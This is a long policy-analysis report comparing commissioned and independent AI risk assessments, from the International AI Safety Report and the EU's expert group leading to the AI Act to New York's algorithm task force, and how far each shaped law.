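# Commissioned and independent AI risk assessments: how each has influenced policy since 2018

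## What counts as commissioned, independent and influential

An AI risk assessment is a study, test or public statement about the harm AI could do, how likely that harm is and what might reduce it. Since 2018, the European Union, New York City, the US Congress, the United Kingdom, California and the United Nations have each convened experts or paid for reports on these risks. Over the same period, researchers have tested commercial systems on their own initiative, campaign groups have called for bans, and scientists and company employees have signed open letters.

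A *commissioned assessment* is one that a government or intergovernmental body requested, convened or paid for. An *independent assessment* is one that somebody began without such a request, whoever funds it. It is hard to establish whether the two differ in what they change in law or official practice. Independence comes in degrees, and some commissioned authors have more freedom than some independent ones. Laws have many causes, so a report that came before a law may have contributed little to it. Governments may also commission assessments on subjects where they already plan to act.

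### Six control points

A sponsor can shape an assessment at six *control points*: the question, the authors, the funding, access to information, review before release, and publication. The *International AI Safety Report*, which synthesizes research on the risks of the most capable general-purpose AI systems, illustrates most of them. The UK government commissioned it at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, with the support of 28 countries and the European Union. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it.

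Authors who answer a question someone else chose can be honest and still produce a lopsided picture, because the question determines what they leave out. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that the Bletchley project covered only the risks of advanced AI. This excluded recommendation algorithms and facial recognition, which were already in wide use, and the benefits of AI, which many countries cared about just as much. Ireland's representative on the advisory panel recorded a short dissent about the report's "excessively negative" tone.

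A sponsor can control a report by choosing its authors, which is less visible than editing their work. The UK government picked Bengio, and its rulebook for the first edition, *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), left the choice of writers to him and let the participating governments nominate an advisory panel. The sponsor may also be several people with different aims. Hesstvedt and Christensen studied control over Norway's temporary advisory commissions, using interviews with 26 civil servants and academics and data on more than 400 commissions. They expected ministers to control commissions more tightly in politically salient fields, and the civil service's control to depend on the strength of the ministry.

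Private bodies, like public ones, depend on their funders. Pouget and colleagues considered the International Science Council, a non-governmental organisation that coordinates scientific bodies worldwide, as a possible future host for the Bengio report. They observed that the council often raises funds project by project, so its independence would depend partly on who paid. An open letter that no official requested may likewise come from an organisation with a handful of donors, or from employees of the companies it concerns. Industry funding can also affect assessments indirectly. Tony Oweke, who formerly represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) that industry funds so much AI research that the field favours commercial applications and neglects effects on society. A panel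 that reviews this research will inherit the same bias even if no one puts pressure on its members.

Independent authors tend to be weakest on access to information. They can test a product that is on sale, but they need the developer's cooperation to learn most of what happens inside the company. A developer that can withdraw its cooperation has some of a sponsor's power without funding the work. Commissioned authors can face the same problem. Bengio's first edition drew on published sources and had no means of including classified or proprietary data, although much of the most current evidence on advanced systems belongs to companies. Pouget and colleagues warned that competition and legal worries could influence what companies choose to share. They suggested having trusted intermediaries collect company data, then aggregate and anonymise it before release.

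Review before release ranges from a courtesy to a veto. Governments read the drafts of UNSCEAR, the UN's scientific committee on atomic radiation, but do not approve them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say that a panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations gave "technical feedback only" on the current AI report, while the writers had "full discretion" over the content. Under the 2024 rules, the chair settles disputes that discussion cannot resolve, and panel members who still disagree may have their view noted in a footnote or appendix. Bengio and colleagues also thank 18 companies for reviewing the 2026 edition, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

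Control over publication covers timing, ownership and, in the extreme case, whether the public sees the work. The UK government took Crown copyright in the first edition and promised an open process, subject to government confidentiality and security classification. The deadlines followed government summits, with an interim version due for the Seoul summit in May 2024 and a full one before the Paris summit in February 2025. Independent authors usually have the most freedom over publication, since they can publish whenever they like.

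These arrangements make the Bengio report a state project in its mandate and much of its staffing, but close to an academic one in its drafting. On the page for the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), British officials classed it as an "Independent report" and also explained that the UK had commissioned Bengio to deliver it and housed the secretariat in its own AI Safety Institute. Both descriptions are fair, because who commissioned the work is a separate matter from how free its authors were.

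### What authors exchange for a hearing

Authors accept some control over their work because officials find it easier to ignore work they didn't request. Environmental policy researchers described this trade-off long before governments took much interest in AI. In *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), David Cash and colleagues argued that efforts to bring science into decisions are more likely to succeed when the people running them make the information more salient, credible and legitimate at the same time.

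The definitions come from a companion paper, *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002), which takes the user's point of view throughout. Information is salient if it bears on a choice the user faces and arrives in time. A farmer, for example, needs to know when the rain will come as well as how much will fall. Information is credible if the user finds it scientifically plausible and technically adequate. It is legitimate if the user thinks the process was fair and took account of the values and interests at stake. Few officials can check the science themselves, so they often judge credibility by who took part and which organisations backed the work.

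On this account, an assessment must reach a minimum on all three qualities, and a surplus of one does not make up for a lack of another. Cash and colleagues give the example of the Global Biodiversity Assessment. The countries in the biodiversity treaty, its main intended readers, had little interest in the questions the assessors asked and largely ignored the answers. The qualities can also conflict. When decision-makers help to frame the work, experts are more likely to answer a useful question, but the answer is also more likely to look political. The organisers of the US National Assessment of Climate Change addressed this by having regional groups help to set the agenda before a more select set of experts did the analysis.

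Cash and colleagues drew on water management, farming, fisheries and El Niño forecasting. They said that minimum levels exist but did not try to specify them. This makes the scheme better at explaining a failure afterwards than at predicting one, since a critic can nearly always find something that an ignored report lacked. The scheme does help to show what a report gains from being commissioned. A government that asks for a report has already declared the subject relevant, and a panel of national nominees makes the process look fair to the countries that nominated them, so the remaining risk is to the report's credibility.

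### The climate panel's line-by-line approval

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, is the standard example of this trade-off. Its member governments are heavily involved at the start and end of each report, and scientists do the work in between.

De Pryck, in *Governmental Approval*, studied the process partly by watching the IPCC's plenary sessions between 2014 and 2022. Governments first decide whether to have a report at all, and when. After a scoping meeting, they approve an outline of chapter titles and short bullet points. Arguments over wording start at this stage, and some delegations have opposed the term "fossil fuel". Authors then draft on their own. Under the IPCC's procedures (2018), experts review the first draft, and both experts and governments review the second. Finally, government delegates go through the summary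 for policymakers line by line, with the scientists who wrote it in the room.

The line-by-line procedure covers less of the report than people often suppose. The IPCC (2024) distinguishes three grades of endorsement:

- *Approval*, for the summaries, means agreement on every line.
- *Adoption*, for the synthesis reports that draw several volumes together, means agreement section by section.
- *Acceptance*, for the full chapters, means that governments regard the text as comprehensive, objective and balanced, without debating its wording.

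After the summary is approved, authors may still amend a chapter to match it, provided they list the changes in writing.

An approval session usually takes a week, or two if it is online. Delegates take up a sentence and ask for changes, and the authors reply from the podium. If a few delegations remain unhappy, the chair may send them to a "huddle" at the back of the hall. If many do, a formal contact group takes over, with one chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. The sentence passes when nobody asks for the floor. If the delegates cannot agree, they can record the disagreement or delete the sentence. They cannot easily rewrite it against the authors' wishes, De Pryck explains, because that would expose the whole organisation to severe criticism.

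Governments that have approved a sentence find it awkward to dispute it later in the climate negotiations, and campaigners have used the approved summaries as evidence in court. But authors who expect a fight may censor themselves, and delegates can add caveats until a sentence has little content. During approval of the 2014 summary on cutting emissions, governments fought over a graph that grouped countries' emissions by income and a paragraph on how well the Kyoto Protocol had worked, both of which touched on the talks that led to the Paris Agreement. Some of the authors said afterwards that they had produced a summary *by* policymakers. But authors have leverage too. The philosopher John Broome recalled that delegates nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice from another report in the same series, and became cooperative once the authors threatened to resign. De Pryck also judges that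 most government comments make the text clearer.

Approval also does not oblige a government to do anything. In 2018 the United States approved the summary of the panel's report on 1.5°C of warming, but stated for the record that this did not mean it endorsed all the findings. At the next UN climate conference, it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in refusing to "welcome" the report.

The procedure is also slow for AI, since an IPCC cycle takes five to seven years. Pouget and colleagues concluded that no single process could be quick, rigorous and acceptable to every government, so they proposed two: a slow UN report with deep involvement from member states, and a yearly report controlled by scientists. Oweke agrees that too much government involvement damages credibility and too little makes the findings irrelevant. However, the UN eventually gave its own AI panel more distance from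 governments than the IPCC has.

### Four levels of influence

In *The influence of advisory commissions on policy debates*, Christensen and Hesstvedt ask why some official reports shape debate while others are ignored. Even a report that gets attention may not change what an agency does. An assessment can put a subject on the agenda, shape the text of a rule, help get the rule adopted, or help get it carried out. It may succeed at one stage and fail at the next, as when lawmakers borrow a report's definitions for a bill that never passes.

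| Level | Evidence of influence | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda | Officials take up the subject after the assessment appears, and refer to it | A scandal or a new product in the same months |
| Text | A draft rule shares a definition, threshold or phrase that appeared first in the assessment | Both drew on the same older source |
| Adoption | Lawmakers change position after the assessment and give it as a reason | The votes were already there |
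| Carrying out | An agency hires, inspects, fines or reports progress on the points the assessment raised | The agency announces a plan and stops |

Influence at the last level depends heavily on whether anyone has a *duty to respond*, a rule that requires a named body to answer the findings, usually by a deadline.

Political scientists who study lobbying have struggled with the same measurement problem for decades. Dür (2008) reviewed their methods in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* and found faults in every one. A researcher who looks at only one stage of policymaking can badly misjudge influence. If a European directive passes with hardly any lobbying, the lobbyists may have been powerless, or they may have shaped the proposal before the European Commission published it and had no reason to lobby later.

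Four kinds of evidence are available, and the order of events is the easiest to collect. It rules out any assessment published after the decision, but publication beforehand is only the minimum requirement for influence. Dür cites Maria Green Cowles's study of the European Round Table of Industrialists, a business group, and the Single European Act. Cowles relied on timing, the group's access to decision-makers and the appearance of its ideas in the decisions, which together make a much stronger case than timing alone. Tracing events this way is biased towards finding no influence, because a strict researcher may wrongly conclude there was none when the important conversation was private and left a gap in the evidence.

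Matching text is stronger evidence of influence, provided that the match is distinctive. A shared numerical threshold with no earlier source would be good evidence, but a shared reference to "trustworthy AI" would show very little. Researchers who study lobbying use a broader version of this test and measure how close the outcome came to what a group wanted. Dür notes that a group can score poorly on this measure and still have had influence, because it may have prevented something worse. The measure works better for assessments with explicit demands, such as a campaign group's call for a ban, which can be compared directly with the law. Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, so their influence has to be traced through borrowed definitions or what officials come to regard as settled.

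Decision-makers' statements are the most direct evidence of influence, but also the easiest to distort. Lobbyists advertise their impact, while officials insist that they decide freely. Dür reports that in European trade policy, non-governmental organisations (NGOs) complain that business has all the influence, and business lobbyists complain about the power of NGOs. Statements about AI assessments probably favour commissioned work. A minister who asked for a report has good reason to credit it, because doing so justifies the expense and offers some protection from criticism, but has much less reason to credit a campaigner who embarrassed the ministry. A statement that goes against the speaker's interest deserves more weight.

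The remaining kind of evidence concerns what would probably have happened without the assessment. Nobody can observe this directly, but drafts from before the assessment, earlier promises by ministers, and similar jurisdictions that had no assessment help narrow it down. A researcher also has to decide how large a difference counts as influence. One case study found that an oil companies' forum had little influence on EU rules for shipping oil because it had affected "only" technical questions. Dür objects that the forum had blocked a compensation fund it strongly opposed, which looks like success by any ordinary standard. Dür recommends combining methods because their errors differ.

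### The selection problem

The two groups would be hard to compare even with perfect evidence on each case. Suppose, using invented numbers, that governments commission assessments on 10 subjects and legislation follows on 6 of them, while independent authors publish on 40 other subjects and legislation follows on 8. Commissioned work would then appear three times as effective, at 60% against 20%.

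We can sort the subjects by whether the government's intention to act predated the assessments. The table shows two ways the same totals could arise.

| Invented example | Commissioned: ended in law | Independent: ended in law |
|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 6 of 10 (60%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| Version A, government already meant to act | 5 of 7 (71%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| Version A, government had no such plan | 1 of 3 (33%) | 3 of 30 (10%) |
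| Version B, government already meant to act | 6 of 9 (67%) | 8 of 12 (67%) |
| Version B, government had no such plan | 0 of 1 (0%) | 0 of 28 (0%) |

In version A, the gap of 40 percentage points falls to a little over 20 when similar cases are compared. In version B it disappears, because commissioning had no effect and the whole gap arose from governments commissioning assessments mainly where they were going to legislate anyway. A reader who saw only the top row could not tell which version was true.

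The choice to commission is probably political. In *The politics of policy inquiry commissions*, Hesstvedt and Christiansen (2021) examined whether governing parties in Denmark and Norway appointed commissions more readily under certain political conditions between 1971 and 2017. In *Reflection in the shadow of blame*, Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan used British data to study when politicians appoint an inquiry after a crisis, given that accountability threatens their own political survival. According to *Blame Avoidance and Crisis Inquiries*, empirical studies suggest that the pattern of public blame helps predict whether politicians appoint an inquiry.

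That last motive could bias the numbers the other way. A government that sets up an inquiry to buy time would rather do nothing about the subject. If most commissions were like that, a raw success rate would understate what commissioned authors achieve. The direction of the bias therefore has to be worked out from the record of each case.

Studying commissions alone does not solve this. *The Impact of National Security Commissions* (Tama, 2011) covers all 51 US commissions that reported on national security between 1981 and 2006, rather than just the famous ones, as is usual. Tama tested whether commissions had more impact if they arose from a crisis, if the executive branch created them or if they had a narrow mandate. Each of those conditions might also reflect a government that was already ready to act. A crisis produces laws with or without a commission, and a president who creates a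 panel with a narrow task may already know what the answer should be.

The success rate of independent work is also hard to calculate, because nobody keeps a list of the reports and letters that drew no reaction. People remember the ones that did, and a rate based on those would be far too high. Comparing commissioned and independent assessments on the same subject, from the same place and years, partly avoids this problem, since both sets of authors were dealing with the same government and the same plans. The comparison works best where the government wrote down its plans before appointing anyone to write the commissioned assessment.

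## The European Union's expert group and the campaign for bans

In June 2018 the European Commission, which drafts most EU laws, convened a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG) and asked it for two documents, a set of ethics guidelines and a set of recommendations on policy and investment. According to the AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), the Commission's own plans, published two months earlier, were meant to raise investment, prepare for social and economic change and ensure "an appropriate ethical and legal framework". Some rules were therefore likely whatever the experts wrote, but the plans did not settle what the rules would require or whether they would forbid anything.

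The Commission chose the questions and the authors but had little control over the drafting. Although its staff helped prepare the text, the expert group's members took sole responsibility for the content.

### Who sat in the group

The group had 52 members. In slides for a European Parliament seminar in March 2019, Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz who represented the European University Association, listed 23 people from companies, 19 academics and 10 people from civil society. Only four members were philosophers. In *No red lines*, the journalists Klöver and Fanta counted industry associations together with companies and got 26, half of the group.

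The Commission had first planned to include fewer companies and more civil-society members, according to internal documents described in EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022). The European Trade Union Confederation joined only when one of its affiliates gave up a seat. At least nine of the academics and civil-society members came from institutions with funding ties to large technology companies. Luciano Floridi, for example, headed an Oxford laboratory funded by Google and Microsoft, and Andrea Renda held a Google-funded chair at the College of Europe. Both said the money had not affected their advice. Access Now, a digital-rights organisation that argued for bans as a member of the group, also took money from technology companies.

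Breton (2022), the commissioner who answered Parliament's questions about the membership, said the group needed companies of different sizes and sectors because the two documents covered research, deployment, law and business as well as ethics. He added that members sitting in a personal capacity had declared their interests and that the Commission had checked the declarations. When EUobserver asked to see the declarations, the Commission refused, saying they contained personal data.

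### How "red lines" became "critical concerns"

A *red line* is a use of AI that the law should forbid without weighing its benefits. Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the retailer Zalando, had the job of proposing red lines. They held workshops and drew up a list that included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens as in China, automated identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that hide the fact that they are AI.

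Metzinger told EUobserver that the group's chair, the former Nokia executive Pekka Ala-Pietilä, then instructed him to remove any reference to "non-negotiable" uses. Industry representatives had threatened to leave if the word stayed. Ursula Pachl, the representative of the European consumer organisation BEUC, similarly told Klöver and Fanta that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the industry association DigitalEurope, had made sure that "red lines" came out of the document. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to them but later described the group as "very diverse".

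Metzinger and Pachl had both lost the argument, so their accounts need some support. The draft that the group published in December 2018 supports them in part, though it does not confirm the ultimatum. Its section on disputed uses already had the heading "Critical concerns raised by AI", with a note that the members could not agree on how serious the concerns were. The group had therefore begun to retreat before the public saw any text. The draft was also inconsistent about scoring citizens. In one passage the group wrote that citizens "should never be subject to systematic scoring by government", but in a later one it objected to mass scoring especially when it was disproportionate or lacked a legitimate purpose.

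Some cuts came from outside industry. The draft had a subsection on long-term risks, including artificial consciousness and AI that repeatedly improves itself without supervision. It recommended research on the grounds that the probability might be very low but the harm very high. Klöver and Fanta report that Floridi and the AI ethicist Virginia Dignum threatened to withdraw if the subsection stayed in. The final guidelines reduced it to a footnote, which recorded that some members took such risks seriously and many others considered them unrealistic.

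When a group needs consensus, any member whose resignation would embarrass it has a veto. Contributors to a climate report once threatened to resign to protect a paragraph from government delegates. In the EU's expert group, members used the same threat against one another to remove text, and the Commission did not have to edit anything. The Commission influenced the result mainly by choosing the group's members.

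Metzinger called the outcome *ethics washing*, which he defined in his slides as organising ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation. The evidence for delay is modest. Klöver and Fanta report that the group suspended its discussion of legislation in November 2018 because the guidelines were running late. But the group wrote in its draft guidelines that they were no substitute for regulation. The Commission proposed a binding law two years after the final version, so the charge was wrong if read as a prediction that ethics would replace law.

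There was also a good case for the compromise, some of which Metzinger made himself. In an article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague", but also the best text in the world on the subject. Most earlier codes only listed values, whereas the group derived seven requirements from its values and added a checklist for developers. It wanted developers to assess the effect on fundamental rights before building a system, and people to be able to demand an explanation when AI had a decisive effect on their lives. The companies did not win every argument, either. When Google's representative suggested pasting in part of Google's own ethics principles, other members refused. Companies whose representatives had accepted the seven requirements as good practice would also find it harder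 to call them unreasonable later.

### The bans return as recommendations

The group's second document, published on 26 June 2019, contained 33 recommendations. Pachl and Bonefeld-Dahl shared responsibility for drafting it. Supporters of bans regained some of what they had lost. ALLAI, an organisation whose founders had sat in the group, summarised the document in *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*. The summary's list of highlights began with a ban on AI-enabled mass scoring of individuals. It also included limits on surveillance and biometric tracking, and a call to "define red lines" in dialogue with stakeholders, a task the group had failed to complete itself and now left to others.

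Only the scoring recommendation was a plain ban. Governments were to refrain from "disproportionate" surveillance and "unjustified" tracking, which left open who would decide what was proportionate or justified. VentureBeat's *EU AI experts urge nations to avoid mass surveillance* (2019) quotes a warning few people would dispute, that pervasive surveillance would be "extremely dangerous if pushed to extreme levels". Even the scoring ban's scope was uncertain. *EU should ban AI-powered citizen scoring and mass surveillance, say experts*, a news report that Access Now reposted, asks whether it would cover insurers, lenders and social media platforms.

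Access Now, whose policy manager Fanny Hidvegi was a member, welcomed the ban but objected that the document's main aim was to get AI into use as fast as possible. Veale, who was outside the group, argued in *A Critical Take on the Policy Recommendations* (2020) that it had neglected the power that comes with control of digital infrastructure. The group also made a less conspicuous request that mattered later, asking policymakers to consider a compulsory assessment for AI systems that could significantly affect people's lives (*Two new developments from the EU High-Level Working Group on AI*, on the law-firm blog Inside Privacy, 2019).

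### From seven requirements to the AI Act

In February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper, a consultation document setting out options for a law. Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, another philosopher in the group, responded in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background. They praised the plan to check high-risk systems before sale and the mention of risks to mental health. But the Commission had not waited for the group's final results or sent its members a copy, and they had learned of it from the press. The Commission had also dropped their proposal for 720 professorships in AI ethics and left out autonomous weapons. Metzinger and Coeckelbergh concluded that the few ethicists in the group had been "nothing but a fig leaf".

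On the requirements, the Commission took more from the group than the two philosophers suggested. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) describes a consultation questionnaire that asked about mandatory rules on training data, record-keeping, information about a system's purpose, robustness and accuracy, and human oversight, all of which have counterparts in the guidelines. The philosophers' complaint that the group had no influence still deserves attention, because members of an official panel normally have reason to overstate their influence.

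The same subjects became the core of the AI Act, which the Commission proposed in April 2021 and the EU adopted in 2024. In the explanatory memorandum accompanying the proposal, the Commission said that the minimum requirements derived from the group's guidelines, which more than 350 organisations had tried out. EUobserver counted five of the guidelines' seven requirements in the proposal. The Commission had left out environmental and social well-being as "too vague for a legal act". The table compares the guidelines with the final Act, whose duties on these points mostly apply only to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, policing and credit scoring.

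| Requirement in the 2019 guidelines | Closest duty in the final AI Act |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Human oversight (Article 14) |
| Technical robustness and safety | Risk management (Article 9); accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) |
| Privacy and data governance | Data quality and governance (Article 10); privacy mostly left to data protection law |
| Transparency | Logs and instructions (Articles 12 and 13); disclosure that a person is dealing with AI (Article 50) |
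| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | No separate duty; checks for bias in data (Article 10) and accessibility rules (Article 16) |
| Societal and environmental well-being | No general duty; voluntary codes of conduct (Article 95) |
| Accountability | No separate duty; technical documentation (Article 11) and quality management (Article 17) |

The group's work features more prominently in the recitals, the non-binding paragraphs that open an EU law and explain its purpose, than in the articles. Recital 27 names the group and lists all seven requirements, but describes them as non-binding principles. Parliament had tried to go further in its 2023 version, which contained an article of general principles for all AI systems, taken largely from the guidelines. The Öko-Institut's *The European Parliament's amendments to the AI Act* welcomed the inclusion of "social and environmental well-being".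 Negotiators removed the article in the final talks.

There is good evidence that the expert group influenced the text of the law. The same subjects appear in its guidelines, then in its questionnaire and finally in the law's articles. The European Commission, which appointed the group, also describes its work as "central" to the Commission's approach, but this is weaker evidence. The Commission also drew on existing product-safety law for many of the compliance requirements, such as technical files and checks before sale.

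The group's influence on the prohibitions is harder to establish. The 2021 proposal banned certain kinds of manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable people, social scoring by public authorities and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places. Press coverage such as ITPro's *EU proposes strict regulations to curb AI misuse* highlighted the scoring ban, which the group had recommended in 2019. But China's social credit system was in the news throughout these years, and the group and the Commission may both have been reacting to it.

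Long-term risks, which the group had reduced to a footnote in 2019, entered EU law five years later through the final Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models. Recital 110 mentions problems of control and models that copy themselves. Parliament began adding rules for general-purpose models after the release of ChatGPT, and an open letter in March 2023 calling for a pause in training the largest models added to the pressure.

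### The campaign for a longer list

Civil-society organisations were meanwhile campaigning for bans on their own initiative. In 2020, after several American cities had banned police use of facial recognition, a coalition launched Reclaim Your Face, a campaign against biometric mass surveillance. In January 2021, three months before the Commission published its proposal, about 60 organisations led by the network European Digital Rights asked it to include red lines. In November 2021 more than 110 organisations signed a joint statement with amendments to the proposal, and in July 2023 about 150 wrote to the negotiators of the final text.

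Access Now and BEUC, which took part in the campaign, had both been members of the expert group. Nathalie Smuha, who had coordinated the group's work for the Commission, contributed to an academic reply to the proposal, *How the EU can achieve legally trustworthy AI* (Smuha, 2021). The reply called the list of prohibitions incomplete, criticised the lack of a mechanism for revising it and recommended a ban on emotion recognition. People who had worked on a commissioned assessment were thus producing independent ones two years later, with detailed knowledge of how the official text had been developed.

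The campaign's other main demand was that organisations assess a risky system's effect on people's rights before using it. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2021) wanted these assessments to begin when a system was only an idea and to continue after its release. It asked the EU to specify which events would trigger an assessment, and to give priority to harm to marginalised groups.

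Parliament adopted its amendments in June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. It then had to agree on a text with the Council, which represents the member governments. They reached a deal in December.

| Campaign demand | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban social scoring | Public authorities only | Public and private bodies | Public and private bodies |
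| Ban live facial recognition in public places | Police only, with exceptions | Full ban | Police only, with exceptions and prior authorisation |
| Ban emotion recognition | No ban | Policing, borders, work and education | Work and education, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Ban predictive policing | No ban | Broad ban | Only predictions about individuals based solely on profiling or personality |
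| Ban biometric sorting by sensitive traits | No ban | Ban | Ban on inferring traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation, with a police exception |
| Ban predictive systems used against migrants | No ban | No ban | No ban |
| Require rights assessments before use | None | Nearly all users of high-risk systems | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and some lenders and insurers |

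In the final Act, the prohibitions are in Article 5 and the rights assessment is in Article 27. The campaign did only moderately well against its own demands, since most of its bans came with an exception, usually for the police, and the Act exempts systems used only for national security. It did much better relative to the Commission's proposal, because Article 27 and three of the bans it wanted were added later. Dür had warned that the distance between a group's demands and the outcome is a poor guide to its influence.

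The commissioned expert group called for an early version of Article 27's fundamental rights assessment in its April 2019 guidelines, well before the joint statement. The Commission left the assessment out of its proposal, and the experts' advice did not oblige it to explain why. The campaigners then asked for it, and Parliament added it. The campaign has a better claim than the expert group to have helped get the assessment adopted, but the final article is much narrower than what ECNL wanted. The duty applies to the first use of a system, with updates when the circumstances change. Mantelero (2025), in *The AI Act*, wrote that its implementation was still under way and that it needed clearer criteria.

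### Lobbying, legal form and police interests

Critics of both processes tend to blame corporate lobbying. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), which campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, reported that 78% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with corporate interests. It also described how the start-ups Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany gained access to ministers and heads of government. France and Germany then opposed strict rules for general-purpose models, and the December deal dropped most of the binding obligations Parliament had proposed for these models, including checks on fundamental rights.

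The timing, the access and the match between the companies' and their governments' positions make this a fairly strong case. But it concerns general-purpose models, so it cannot explain the police exceptions in Article 5, where interior ministries had the most to lose from a full ban.

Companies were also less hostile to regulation than this account implies. Tallberg and colleagues studied the 2020 consultation, which drew 1,216 responses, and analysed 505 from organisations in the EU. They averaged each respondent's answers on scales from 1 to 5, then estimated the typical score for each type of organisation:

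| Type of respondent | Concern about AI | Importance of mandatory requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGO | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Other, including trade unions and public authorities | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses were less worried and wanted laxer rules, and the gap was wider in countries with a stronger commercial AI sector. But their average score of 4.18 means they still rated the mandatory requirements as at least "important". This helps to explain why so much of the group's list became law, because the companies it would bind had mostly accepted it in principle. They may have been more accommodating in a public questionnaire than in private meetings. The questions behind these scores also did not cover bans, so the study does not show whether companies opposed them.

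In *What Survives Legalisation?*, a master's thesis at Leiden University, Lake (2026) offers a different explanation. Lake compared submissions to the same consultation with the final Act and found that demands about oversight, regulatory design and administrative responsibility survived better than broad claims about values or strategy. On this view, the legal process removes demands that an authority could not enforce, regardless of who made them. That fits the Commission's treatment of environmental and social well-being, which it dropped for this reason.

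Enforceability does not explain what happened to the bans. A total ban on live facial recognition in public places would have been easy to enforce, and simpler to apply than the final version with its exceptions and authorisations. Parliament's broad rights assessment was also specific enough to enforce, but the negotiators still narrowed it. Governments probably wanted the technology for their police, and many organisations didn't want the paperwork. Lake's comparison also shows which ideas lasted, but not who brought them into the law.

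The campaign's influence is also hard to separate from that of the EU's data protection authorities, which in June 2021 called for a general ban on facial recognition in public places and a ban on most emotion recognition. The Commission had formally requested their opinion, so it counts as a commissioned assessment under the definition used here, but it was closer to the campaigners' position than to the Commission's. A member of Parliament who voted for the bans in 2023 could have relied on the opinion or on the campaign. The campaign probably helped to keep the subject under discussion for three years and gave Parliament ready-made amendments, but there is no record of how many votes it changed.

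### The simplification package

The prohibitions took effect in February 2025. The requirements for most high-risk systems and the rights assessment in Article 27 were to follow in August 2026, and the requirements for AI built into regulated products in August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these requirements in its "digital omnibus", a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were late, and the Commission wanted the requirements to apply only after the standards were ready, or by December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and policing and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It did not propose to weaken the prohibitions.

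In May 2026 negotiators for Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed to make those two dates fixed. Under that agreement, the duties most influenced by the expert group start 16 months late for uses such as hiring and policing, and 12 months late for AI in regulated products. The assessment that the campaigners had won also starts 16 months late. The negotiators also agreed to add to Article 5 a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The immediate cause was a public outcry in January over sexualised images that people had made with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI.

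## New York's algorithm task force and the independent tests of facial recognition

In 2018 New York City asked a task force to advise on the systems its agencies were using, but didn't show the members any of those systems for almost eleven months. The EU's expert group hadn't needed such access because it wrote about AI in general. Over the same period, researchers and civil-liberties lawyers tested facial recognition products that anyone could buy, and American cities soon began banning their police from using them.

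### A disclosure bill becomes a task force

An *automated decision system* is software that makes a decision or helps an official to make one. Public agencies use these systems to match pupils to schools, detect benefit fraud and predict where crime will happen. In August 2017 James Vacca, who chaired the New York City Council's technology committee, introduced a bill to make agencies publish their systems' source code and let the public test them. *Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson, 2019) describes how most of the bill was cut. City officials objected that publication would create security risks and help people to "game" the systems. A later draft required a public list of every system and its purpose, and added a task force. In December the sponsors removed all disclosure requirements and kept only the task force. The Council passed the bill 47 to 0, and it became Local Law 49 of 2018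 without the mayor's signature.

The law gave the task force 18 months to make recommendations on six subjects:

- which systems should come under new procedures
- how people affected by a decision could get an explanation
- how to find out whether a system disproportionately affects a protected group, such as one defined by race or disability
- what to do for people harmed by such a system
- what to tell the public about each system
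- whether the city could archive old systems and their data

The law gave the task force's members no power to demand information. The mayor had to publish their report within ten days of receiving it, but nobody had to respond to it, and the law expressly said that agencies did not have to follow its recommendations.

Mayor Bill de Blasio chose the members of the New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force. Its final report (2019) lists three co-chairs, all city officials, and 17 other members. Six of the 17 worked for city agencies, including the police and children's services. The other 11 were mostly academics and civil-rights advocates, along with a researcher at Microsoft and the head of a technology industry association. The mayor appointed several people whom a coalition of advocates had suggested, including Meredith Whittaker, co-founder of the AI Now Institute, a New York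 University research centre that studies the social effects of AI. The outsiders had a narrow majority, but it gave them little power because the group worked by consensus and city officials chaired it.

### Almost a year without an example

The task force spent much of its first year debating how to define an automated decision system. The law covered any computerised algorithm that helped to make a decision, which, read literally, included a spreadsheet with a summation formula. Some members wanted to keep the definition broad so that it would cover every important system. Others thought it would burden the agencies with paperwork about trivial tools, and the members never agreed on a replacement.

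Several task force members kept asking the city for real examples. Two of them, the computer scientist Julia Stoyanovich and the Microsoft researcher Solon Barocas, complained to the City Council in April 2019. In their *Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas before New York City Council*, they said that the city had not identified "even a single system" despite numerous requests. Officials had suggested only the day before the hearing that two examples might follow at some point. The members had also designed "ADS Cards", standard forms for agencies to describe their systems, but the city had made them abandon the idea for reasons they did not know.

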